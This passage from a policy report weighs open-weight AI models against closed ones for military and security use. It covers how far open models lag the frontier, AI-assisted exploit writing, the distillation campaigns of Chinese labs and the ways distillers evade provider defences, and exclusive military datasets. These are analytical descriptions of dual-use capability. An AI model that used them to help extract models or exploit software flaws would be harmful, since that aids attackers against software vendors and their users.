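By this measure, most major open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, but its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out in the four weeks since.

Release-day figures therefore make the lag look shorter than it usually is. K3's weights came out in late July and K3.1 Pro's on 5 November. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag would have grown from about three months to more than six, then dropped to two on the day K3.1 Pro appeared. A state that relies on open models uses them throughout this cycle, so Epoch's method, which averages over every day, is a better guide to the lag it can expect.

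The highest estimate came in late November, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The estimate starts from a lag of three to six months and adds the possible effect of tighter limits on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation. The article doesn't measure a nine-month lag in any model, though it cites a large difference in Intelligence Index scores, 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro.

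That 18-point difference can't be compared with earlier ones because the index has changed. The best open models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and K3 was 3 points behind the leader at the start of September. Since then Artificial Analysis has added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. Western laboratories also made a real jump, which accounts for some of the difference. The Raschka and Epoch figures together suggest that open models were about three months behind in general ability in early December and further behind in hacking. A nine-month lag remains possible if the next open releases are late or weak.

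### What a few months are worth to an army

Armed forces can lose a lead of a few months by taking years to field a system, as in the adoption argument, or by choosing a model too early. If a contractor chooses the best closed model for a new aircraft five years before it enters service, and the contract doesn't allow the model to change, the crews will start with a five-year-old model. If a rival chooses an open model six months behind the frontier one year before its aircraft enters service, its crews will start with the equivalent of an 18-month-old frontier model.

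The same applies after a system enters service. Suppose state A uses the best closed models but replaces them only every three years, while state B uses open models six months behind and replaces them every year. Between replacements, state A's model goes from current to three years behind the frontier, an average lag of 18 months. State B's goes from six months behind to 18, an average of 12 months. State A would have to replace its models every two years to match state B. A six-month lead in models therefore reduces the average lag as much as shortening the replacement interval by a year.

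This treats newer as better, which isn't true of every task. Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, show how uneven the gap is:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 66.4 |
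| Scientific work at the command line (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 38.1 | 68.1 |
| Programming (Program Bench) | 31.5 | 65.0 |

A state would gain almost nothing from the closed model on the first two tests. All the models in the comparison, including other open ones, score above 90 on the science questions, which leaves little room for a lead. On the last two tests, the best closed model scores about twice as high. Routine military paperwork probably resembles the first two tests. A lead is valuable for tasks that open models still fail at, if the armed forces can use the better model before the gap closes.

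### Finding software flaws

Hacking meets both conditions. It needs no factory or long training programme, and in the joint test of K3, some closed models could take full control of a target where open ones couldn't. The effects of hacking can also outlast the lead. An attacker who uses a superior model to break into a rival's network in April may still have access in October, when everyone has an equally good model. A defender who finds a flaw first and repairs it stops later attackers from using it, whatever model they have.

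There are signs that this contest has begun. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported evidence that AI was finding software flaws at scale, with a spike in disclosures after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) described a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI was lowering the barriers to attack and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. Uren says the agencies no longer believe governments can keep these abilities from malicious actors.

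AISI therefore describes the lag as time for defenders who already have the best closed models to prepare. How much this helps depends on how fast they act. If the lag is six months and a software company needs two to find and repair a flaw, its customers have four months to install the update. That is enough for an office that updates its computers weekly, but it may not be for a warship or hospital scanner that receives new software once a year.

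Publishing a fix can also shorten the time defenders have. In October, Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Finding an unknown flaw may require a frontier model, but a published fix shows attackers where to look, and a model several months behind can then write the attack. Finding flaws first therefore helps defenders little unless users get the update almost as soon as the fix becomes public.

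Defenders can use open models too, but attackers may adapt faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open releases of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

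The benchmarks don't establish how much a state could achieve with a few months' lead. ExploitBench uses already-known flaws, so it measures the ability to exploit flaws more than the ability to discover them. The simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Armed forces also guard their most important networks better than the small, weakly defended systems that AISI and CAISI concluded K3 could attack. But an attacker needs only one route in, and an advantage of 20 successes to none on the hardest exploits would be very valuable to a state ready to use it within months.

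## Whether open models can keep up without the closed laboratories

Open models' lag of a few months helps a state that relies on them only if the lag doesn't grow. It may grow, because some open-model developers train on the outputs of the closed models they are trying to match, and no company has to keep publishing its weights. The US government has also considered restricting the leading Chinese open models.

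### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a teacher model, keeps the best answers and trains its own student model to reproduce them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many examples, according to its report carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* in November 2026. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

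A teacher model can supply grades and reasoning as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which provides the rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also obtained worked examples in bulk by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

The student model still needs its own pre-training. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion, less than 1% of even a one-trillion-token pre-training run. At Fable 5's July price of $50 per million output tokens, that much text would cost about $340,000. Distillation can't replace pre-training, but it is a very cheap source of post-training examples that would otherwise require experts or long experiments.

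Developers who publish nothing can also train their systems on closed models' outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (August 2026) carried an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### The accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around the restriction, often through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

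| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its records, but the detail makes its claim that the companies collected Claude's answers credible. The records can't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

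In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies say the six firms have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how the firms develop models.

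The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect effort rather than results. Some of their details are also imprecise. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those models came out, so they could only have helped with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published with open weights.

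The most contested claim is that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made it on 22 July. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普：別封殺中國開源AI模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese-language news site, gives the objections. Fable returned to public service on 1 July and K3 appeared on 16 July, and Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, said that distillation alone could not produce a frontier-level model in that time. This is a good argument against K3 being a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Fable had also been available before its suspension in June, and a developer can add a teacher model's answers late in training.

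Chinese officials told American counterparts in Chengdu in July that distillation is a standard technique, Reuters reported. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The technique is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

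The dispute is therefore mostly about permission. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint odd from an industry that has faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books.

### Defences

In February Anthropic relied mainly on detection. It used software to spot suspicious patterns in requests, checked educational and start-up accounts more strictly and shared warning signs with other companies. In September the agencies urged providers to also make the stolen answers less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists their suggestions, such as limiting the depth of reasoning shown to a suspect, reaching the same correct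 answer by different paths, or switching the suspect to a weaker model without notice.

Distillers can get around some of these defenses. The agencies report that distillers switch automatically between cloud services when one blocks them, and test the quality of replies to detect tampering. Providers also risk mistaking an ordinary customer for a distiller and secretly giving them a worse model than the one they paid for.

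A laboratory can protect its best model more reliably by not selling it. Francis (2026), who heads a company that makes AI for police forces, suggests in Palladium magazine that the US government should help pay for the strongest models and keep their full abilities for itself and its partners, while the public gets weaker versions. Anthropic already restricts Mythos in a similar way. Distillers could still learn from the public versions, but they would have more left to discover on their own. The laboratories would lose sales under this arrangement.

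### Why firms give models away

Distillation helps the open route only if developers publish the resulting models. They have commercial reasons to do so. A free model can attract outside developers, become the standard that others build on, or undercut a competitor's main product. The publisher then earns money from something else, such as cloud services.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, examined which companies can afford to release models for free by comparing share prices around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3. In the three days around K3's release, shares in Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) fell 35.1% and shares in MiniMax fell 17.1%. Alibaba lost 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, while Xiaomi gained 3.9%. These three also publish strong open models, but they are large conglomerates that can earn from them through other products. Taboga warns that other news moved markets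 in the same days, so the figures are only suggestive, but they fit the view that specialist laboratories will find free release hardest to sustain.

K3 shows how a specialist can give away its weights and still sell the model. Moonshot sold access for eleven days before publishing the weights, charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepSeek had published R1's weights on the day it announced the model. Most customers will buy K3 as a service, from Moonshot or another provider, because running it takes so much hardware. A specialist short of money could lengthen the delay, or publish only smaller models and keep its best one closed. The draft Chinese export controls that CNAS reported could lead developers to do the same.

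Some American commentators see a strategic motive behind China's free models. Peter Burns argues in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* that China subsidises them to remove the profits that pay for American research. Chinese state support is real, but the market reaction fits his argument poorly. K3's release hurt Chinese rivals much more than American ones, and Taboga reports that closed models continued to gain users after R1.

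If such a campaign did succeed, it would also damage the open route. Francis notes that research and training can account for over half of a leading laboratory's computing costs, and a company that only hosts an open model avoids those costs. Competition from free models could lead the closed laboratories to spend less on frontier development. Developers who distil closed models would then have weaker teacher models and would have to pay for more of the discoveries themselves.

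### The American debate over restrictions

In July 2026, after K3 appeared, reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models prompted a burst of lobbying. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 small technology companies, asked the president not to restrict American developers' access to Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban on downloads wouldn't stop the models from spreading. One member, Suhail Doshi, said a ban would force hundreds of companies to close immediately, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*.

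Two days later 25 larger companies published the open letter that Nvidia promoted. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories ask Washington to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction and to leave ordinary distillation alone. None of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Many of them stood to gain from cheap models, which increase demand for chips, servers and cloud services.

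Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never sought a ban. He argued that a rule about what American businesses may download would not affect the model he fears most, one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He wants tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

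Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, also pressed for action. He wrote to the commerce secretary on 29 July about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. His office's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026) describes the letter as a call for a coordinated response to China's strategy of spreading its AI.

The White House would not confirm any plan that month. Politico's sources said senior officials had discussed the issue but had not seriously considered an outright ban. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions or trade restrictions on companies that had stolen intellectual property. Francis also describes a "soft ban", in which regulatory uncertainty scares large companies away from Chinese models without a formal prohibition.

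Any of these measures would mainly affect companies that obey American law. They could reduce Chinese developers' income by shrinking the market for their models and making it risky to host them in the United States, but they would not take the weights away from foreign ministries or criminals. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, therefore describe open weights as a stronger hedge for dependent states than people assume, but a more politically exposed one.

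### Copies that last and age

If every developer stopped publishing models, states would keep the ones they had, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but the frontier would keep advancing. A state whose model was four months behind when publishing stopped would be 16 months behind a year later. Fine-tuning on recent documents would keep the model useful for routine work, but would not give it the new abilities that come from a larger training run.

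The permanence of released weights is also a drawback, because a publisher can't correct a dangerous release. Whether a laboratory should withhold a model with both civilian and harmful uses depends on who would have to wait for it as a result.

### Whom withholding delays

The companies behind the July letter believe that defenders need open models to keep up with attackers. Amodei doubts that this is true in every field, and points to biology, where an attack might take little time and a defence several years. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the problem mathematically.

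Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is freely available. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, and most lack the adversaries' means of getting round a restriction. If a laboratory withholds its model, each group finds an adequate substitute at its own average rate, λ per year. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and release adds that much to the group's expected capability:

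Gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. In Commey's baseline, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95) and defenders take 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). With q equal to 1 for everyone, one year of withholding works out as follows:

| Group | Has a substitute after one year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
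| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other source | 0% | 1.00 |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because the adversaries are more likely to have found a substitute anyway. But it helps opportunistic attackers most. Withholding a model is worthwhile when opportunistic attackers could do serious harm and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It becomes less worthwhile as substitutes become easier to get. Defences against distillation strengthen the case for withholding because they make substitutes harder to get.

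A laboratory can also give selected defenders early access and publish later. The head start works only if the defenders finish their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the early period lasts τ years, the probability is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5, or about five months to deploy), a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer head start could not raise that above one in nine.

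Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for keeping the model closed rose to 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for publishing with safeguards. Open release also always has larger everyday benefits than closed access in the simulation, which favours openness.

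Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, and this is the assumption most at odds with events. When Moonshot publishes a model, both can download it on the same day. Suppose that defenders rely only on public releases, while adversaries can also steal or distil models. With Commey's average time for each group unchanged, the chance that adversaries have the capability after a year and defenders don't is 11%, compared with 30% if the two groups search independently. Since Commey counts a large gap as disproportionately harmful, the independence assumption makes withholding look worse than it should.

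The June order against Anthropic shows the opposite danger. The Next Web describes it as the first export control aimed at particular AI models, and Anthropic objected that other public models already had the capability at issue. If so, the order delayed law-abiding customers and hardly anyone else. Commey's model uses illustrative rates, and nobody has measured how long real adversaries or defenders take, so it is more useful for identifying what a government needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

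### How much of the progress is borrowed

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Amodei takes a position between these, saying that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. Kratsios also told American agencies in April that the copied models don't match the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

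None of them has published the comparison that would settle the matter, between the scores of the same model trained with and without a teacher's answers. The public evidence limits the answer only loosely. The Chinese firms collected outputs from American models on a large scale and switched to a new Claude model within a day, which they would hardly have done if the outputs had little value. But they also pre-trained very large models with few chips, and a teacher's answers could not have done that for them. K3's relative weakness in hacking is also consistent with distillation having helped it elsewhere, though the weakness may have other causes.

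The new defences provide a rough test of how much distillation matters. If they work and it matters as much as Washington believes, the lag should lengthen over the next few model generations. But a longer lag could also result from the further limits on China's access to advanced chips that the United States announced in November.

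## Whether exclusive data gives a military edge that rivals cannot copy

Distillation lets a follower copy much of what a general model can do, but it can't transfer information from footage the model wasn't trained on. The argument that exclusive data gives a lasting lead relies on this, and it also assumes that rivals can't get a state's records or anything nearly as good. Beraja and colleagues' studies of Chinese police contracts left open whether that assumption holds. Armies don't publish contests between their models, so the evidence comes from laboratory tests and two military datasets, one Ukrainian and one Chinese.

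### What counts as a data advantage

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined Kai-Fu Lee's comparison of China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil. CSET asked whether the United States or China had a data advantage in military AI, meaning that one could get more data than the other and was better placed to build military systems because of it. Under this definition, a country with far more data than its rival has no advantage if the data don't suit the system it wants to build.

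CSET therefore called comparisons of national totals oversimplified and argued for judging each application separately. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* similarly concluded that neither country had an overall data advantage in AI generally, and that their relative strengths could be assessed only for specific sectors.

CSET also expected commercial data to be of limited use in combat, because the data a military model needs depends on the environment in which it will work. *The Geopolitics of Data*, The Batch's newsletter summary of the brief, gives the example of a self-driving tank crossing shelled ground, which would learn nothing from the traffic data of civilian self-driving cars. Most of the company records that Beijing can requisition for military use describe shoppers and commuters, which weakens the common argument that this power, which Washington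 lacks, gives China an advantage.

CSET did recognise an advantage from preparing data. A country reaches what CSET calls the experimentation phase when it has stored the data for one application digitally, cleaned and labelled them, and put them into a form that can train a model. Suppose one army has a million hours of unsorted drone video and another has 50,000 frames in which people have marked every artillery piece. The second army can start training a detector at once, while the first still has to find and label the guns. This head start applies only to that task and ends when the first army finishes its own labelling. It lasts longer only if a rival cannot collect the footage.

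Ryseff (2020), a RAND Corporation analyst, agreed in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* that quality matters more than quantity, but thought CSET had conceded too much to China on commercial data. American technology companies have users on most continents, while Chinese companies' data covered little outside China. Ryseff added that the data relevant to a future battlefield mostly concern soldiers, vehicles and exercises, and that armed forces hold more of these data than anyone else. On this view, a military with many allies is more likely to have a data advantage than one whose country has many consumers.

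### What more data buys

The value of extra data usually falls as a dataset grows. A power law is a simple way to describe this:

error = c × D^(−0.1)

Here D is the amount of relevant training data and c is a constant. The exponent of 0.1 is illustrative, since the real value varies with the task and the model. With this exponent, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a cut of about a fifth. Halving the error takes about a thousand times the data.

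| Relevant training data | Error rate | Mistakes in 10,000 sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 10.0% | 1,000 |
| 10 times as much | 7.9% | 794 |
| 100 times as much | 6.3% | 631 |
| 1,000 times as much | 5.0% | 501 |

A state with ten times its rival's data would make about 200 fewer mistakes in every 10,000 sightings. That could save lives, but it is a small gain from so much more data, and a rival with better cameras or more careful operators might make up the difference.

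The formula assumes that all the data are equally relevant. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) shows how much relevance matters. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle, such as the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier, and tested it on 449 real photographs. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, names them correctly and raises fewer false alarms.

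The detector scored 26.6 when trained on 2,250 simulated images and 62.9 when trained on 120 real photographs, eight of each vehicle. With 24 photographs of each, it scored 83.1.

Tripling the real photographs cut the gap to a perfect score by more than half, whereas the power law above predicts a cut of about a tenth. The first relevant examples help much more than later ones. A state with exclusive data therefore has its largest advantage over a rival that has none, and the rival may need few examples to remove most of that advantage. However, the Dutch test was fairly easy because most of its photographs showed vehicles close up. A detector would need far more examples to recognise a half-hidden gun from a drone at night.

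### What general models changed

Eight photographs were enough to be useful because the detector's developers had already trained it on a very large collection of ordinary images, so the Dutch researchers only had to train it to detect 15 new objects. When CSET wrote in 2020, building such a system usually meant collecting a large labelled dataset for each task. A CSET brief in 2021 drew attention to approaches that need little labelled data, and large general models have since made these approaches normal practice.

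This changes one of the conclusions of *Messier than Oil*. Commercial data do transfer to military tasks in that they supply a foundation any state can download, but they still don't supply a finished military system.

Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five general detectors on 3,592 aerial images without extra training. These detectors look for whatever objects a user names. The best had an F1 score of 27.6%, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. Scores ranged from 53% on one collection of images to 12% on another. The detectors failed mostly by confusing categories, and performance improved fifteenfold when Tsourveloudis cut the list of possible objects from 80 to about three.

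Infrared images pose a similar problem. According to *Thermal-Det* (2026), detectors trained on ordinary colour images don't transfer reliably to thermal imagery, even when their training sets were very large. Drones and satellites produce these kinds of images, so a state's labelled examples of them are still valuable.

General models may also create new exclusive data. Staheli (2026), in *Diane Staheli Testimony*, told a US congressional commission on China that when language models help run factories, ports and cities, every action could become a labelled example. A robot either completes its task or fails, and nobody has to mark the result by hand. Staheli said China may have an industrial advantage in these settings. If this works at scale, it would remove much of the preparation that CSET identified as the bottleneck, and the country with the most machines at work would gain most. Staheli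 described this as a possibility and did not measure an effect.

### Specialised models against general ones

A ministry with secret documents can fine-tune a model on them, or it can use retrieval with an unmodified general model. In retrieval, software searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question. If retrieval works as well as training, exclusive data remain valuable, but the state doesn't need a national champion to build a special model from them.

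The best military evidence for specialised training is *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025). Its developers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documentation and websites. They wrote their own tests of combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The model matched or beat GPT-5, except on two tests at particular reasoning settings, and did almost as well on general benchmarks as it had before fine-tuning. It can run on equipment with no outside connection.

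This result is strong evidence that fine-tuning works, but weaker evidence that exclusive data gives an edge, because some of the records came from websites that rivals can also read. The developers also wrote the tests themselves, and GPT-5 has since fallen well behind the frontier.

Comparisons are better controlled in medicine, where researchers have given the same material to general and specialised models. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models draw conclusions from groups of medical studies. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, did better than ordinary Gemma when both relied on their training alone. When retrieval supplied the studies to both models, human experts and AI judges found no significant difference. For this kind of work, spending on good retrieval may improve results more than spending on fine-tuning.

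Specialisation can even make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned version of Llama did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of specialist vocabulary and was more overconfident about medical terms. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), leading general models interpreted experimental evidence better than science-specialised ones, but this comparison is less informative because the models also differed in size and training.

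Small specialised models can beat larger general ones on narrow tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested relation extraction, the task of identifying how people and things named in a text are connected. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters averaged an F1 score of 0.828 across seven general benchmarks, against 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of them fine-tuned. A military intelligence office might want such a tool to chart enemy units. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on German medical text, which made it far more competitive with a model over three times its size, though it then tended to mix languages and give long-winded answers. They filtered the text from a public web collection, so the gain didn't depend on secret data.

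For a ministry, these results favour retrieval for open-ended analysis and fine-tuning for narrow, repeated jobs. Either method can start from a model that rivals also have. Exclusive training data should matter most for cameras and other sensors. A drone's detector, for example, has a fraction of a second and little computing power, so it can't search an archive of footage in flight and has to learn beforehand what enemy vehicles look like.

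### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine has the best-known collection of exclusive military data. Its military filmed the war from thousands of drones, and work on organising the footage began early. The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies* reported that in January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. This spring, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

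Only a small part of the data is labelled. Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's training platform, holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the military's battle-management system. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the ministry, reports that a system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry says private companies could hardly build a comparable dataset.

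The 70% figure shows that the system is useful, but it doesn't measure an edge over rivals. The ministry gives no false alarm rate and no score for a model trained on less footage or on public images. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the performance comes from the 5 million frames and how much from the underlying general model.

Ukraine has chosen to let allies use its battlefield footage. Fedorov opened the platform to them on 12 March, saying that Ukraine wanted faster development of models it could use against Russia (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). A data partnership with Germany followed in April, and on 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In return, Britain has promised Ukraine the help of British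 universities, researchers and technology companies (UK Government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*).

The terms let partners learn from the footage without owning it:

- Companies need a licence, and must have no Russian owners, managers or business interests and no sanctions against them.
- Developers send their code to a secure platform and train there, but can't copy the data, as Ukrainian officials explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.
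- The ministry makes the data anonymous and releases them after a delay, to protect soldiers still fighting.
- Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for drones that must work without communications or satellite navigation, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

Ukrainian firms have a separate channel, the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir's software. More than 100 had access by June. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, public announcements don't specify the data rights or commercial terms, so it isn't clear what Palantir may keep or learn.

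These rules protect the footage better than the models trained on it. Developers want to put the models into drones, and Russian engineers who recovered a drone that came down behind their lines could study the model's weaknesses or use it to label their own footage.

Russia might be able to match Ukraine's dataset without stealing it. It has little need for Ukrainian pictures of Russian tanks, because its own drones film the Ukrainian equipment it wants to recognise. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia's weakness is organisation. Its systems for sharing footage are fragmented and mostly limited to higher headquarters, and it relied heavily on Western servers, which made it hard to save all its drones' video. Russia could fix this with money and time. China might supply the storage and ask for some of the data in return.

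A country that isn't at war can photograph its rivals' tanks at parades, but it can't film them hiding under trees or see how their crews react to a drone. It also lacks Ukraine's records of electronic warfare, which Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence technology, described as far more up to date than anyone in the West realises. Most countries therefore can't easily copy Ukraine's data. Because Russia is fighting in the same war, Ukraine's advantage over it depends mainly on which side labels and uses footage better.

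Developers who work with the data also place less weight on volume. One who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning are the expensive part, and that data and label quality matters far more than model quality. Another said that detecting a distant long-range attack drone and tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres need separate training. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, gave more credit to scale, saying the company's AI had learned from millions of videos.

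### How quickly the data age

Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. At that pace, year-old footage predates eight or nine rounds of changes. Other targets change more slowly. A T-90 tank looks much the same after a year, although its crew may have added cages and nets against drones.

Combat data loses value as it ages, so theft does less damage, but an old archive is also a poor basis for a lasting lead. Fairlamb attributes Ukraine's advantage to constant updating, which requires continuing combat. If the war ended, the flow of new combat data would stop, and within a few years Ukraine's collection might describe a style of fighting that its next opponent had abandoned.

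CSET's point about the environment also applies to combat data. A detector trained on fields and tree lines in eastern Ukraine could perform badly over the sea or in a jungle. The British pilot projects will provide some evidence on how well Ukrainian data work in other settings. One combines the data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, but Britain has not yet published results.

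### A Chinese dataset of American destroyers

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a dataset called Zhousidun on Roboflow, a public website for sharing training images. The name means "Zeus's Shield", a Chinese term for Aegis, the radar and missile system on American destroyers. It contains 608 pictures, mostly of American Arleigh Burke-class ships, with others of ships from Japan, South Korea, Spain, Norway and Australia. Someone had drawn boxes around the radars and missile launchers in each picture.

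Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, think that the account belonged to ShanghaiTech University and that it published the dataset by accident. They don't know the dataset's purpose. Its creator could have been a navy scientist, an academic or a student hoping to impress an employer.

The researchers used it to estimate what a Chinese model trained on the pictures could do. They trained a freely available detector, YOLOv8, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. Then they built a 3D scene of a destroyer at sea and tested the detector on views from many angles. The scores use the same scale as those in the Dutch experiment.

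| Test images | Score out of 100 | Share of components found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Zhousidun pictures | 92.6 | Not given | Not given |
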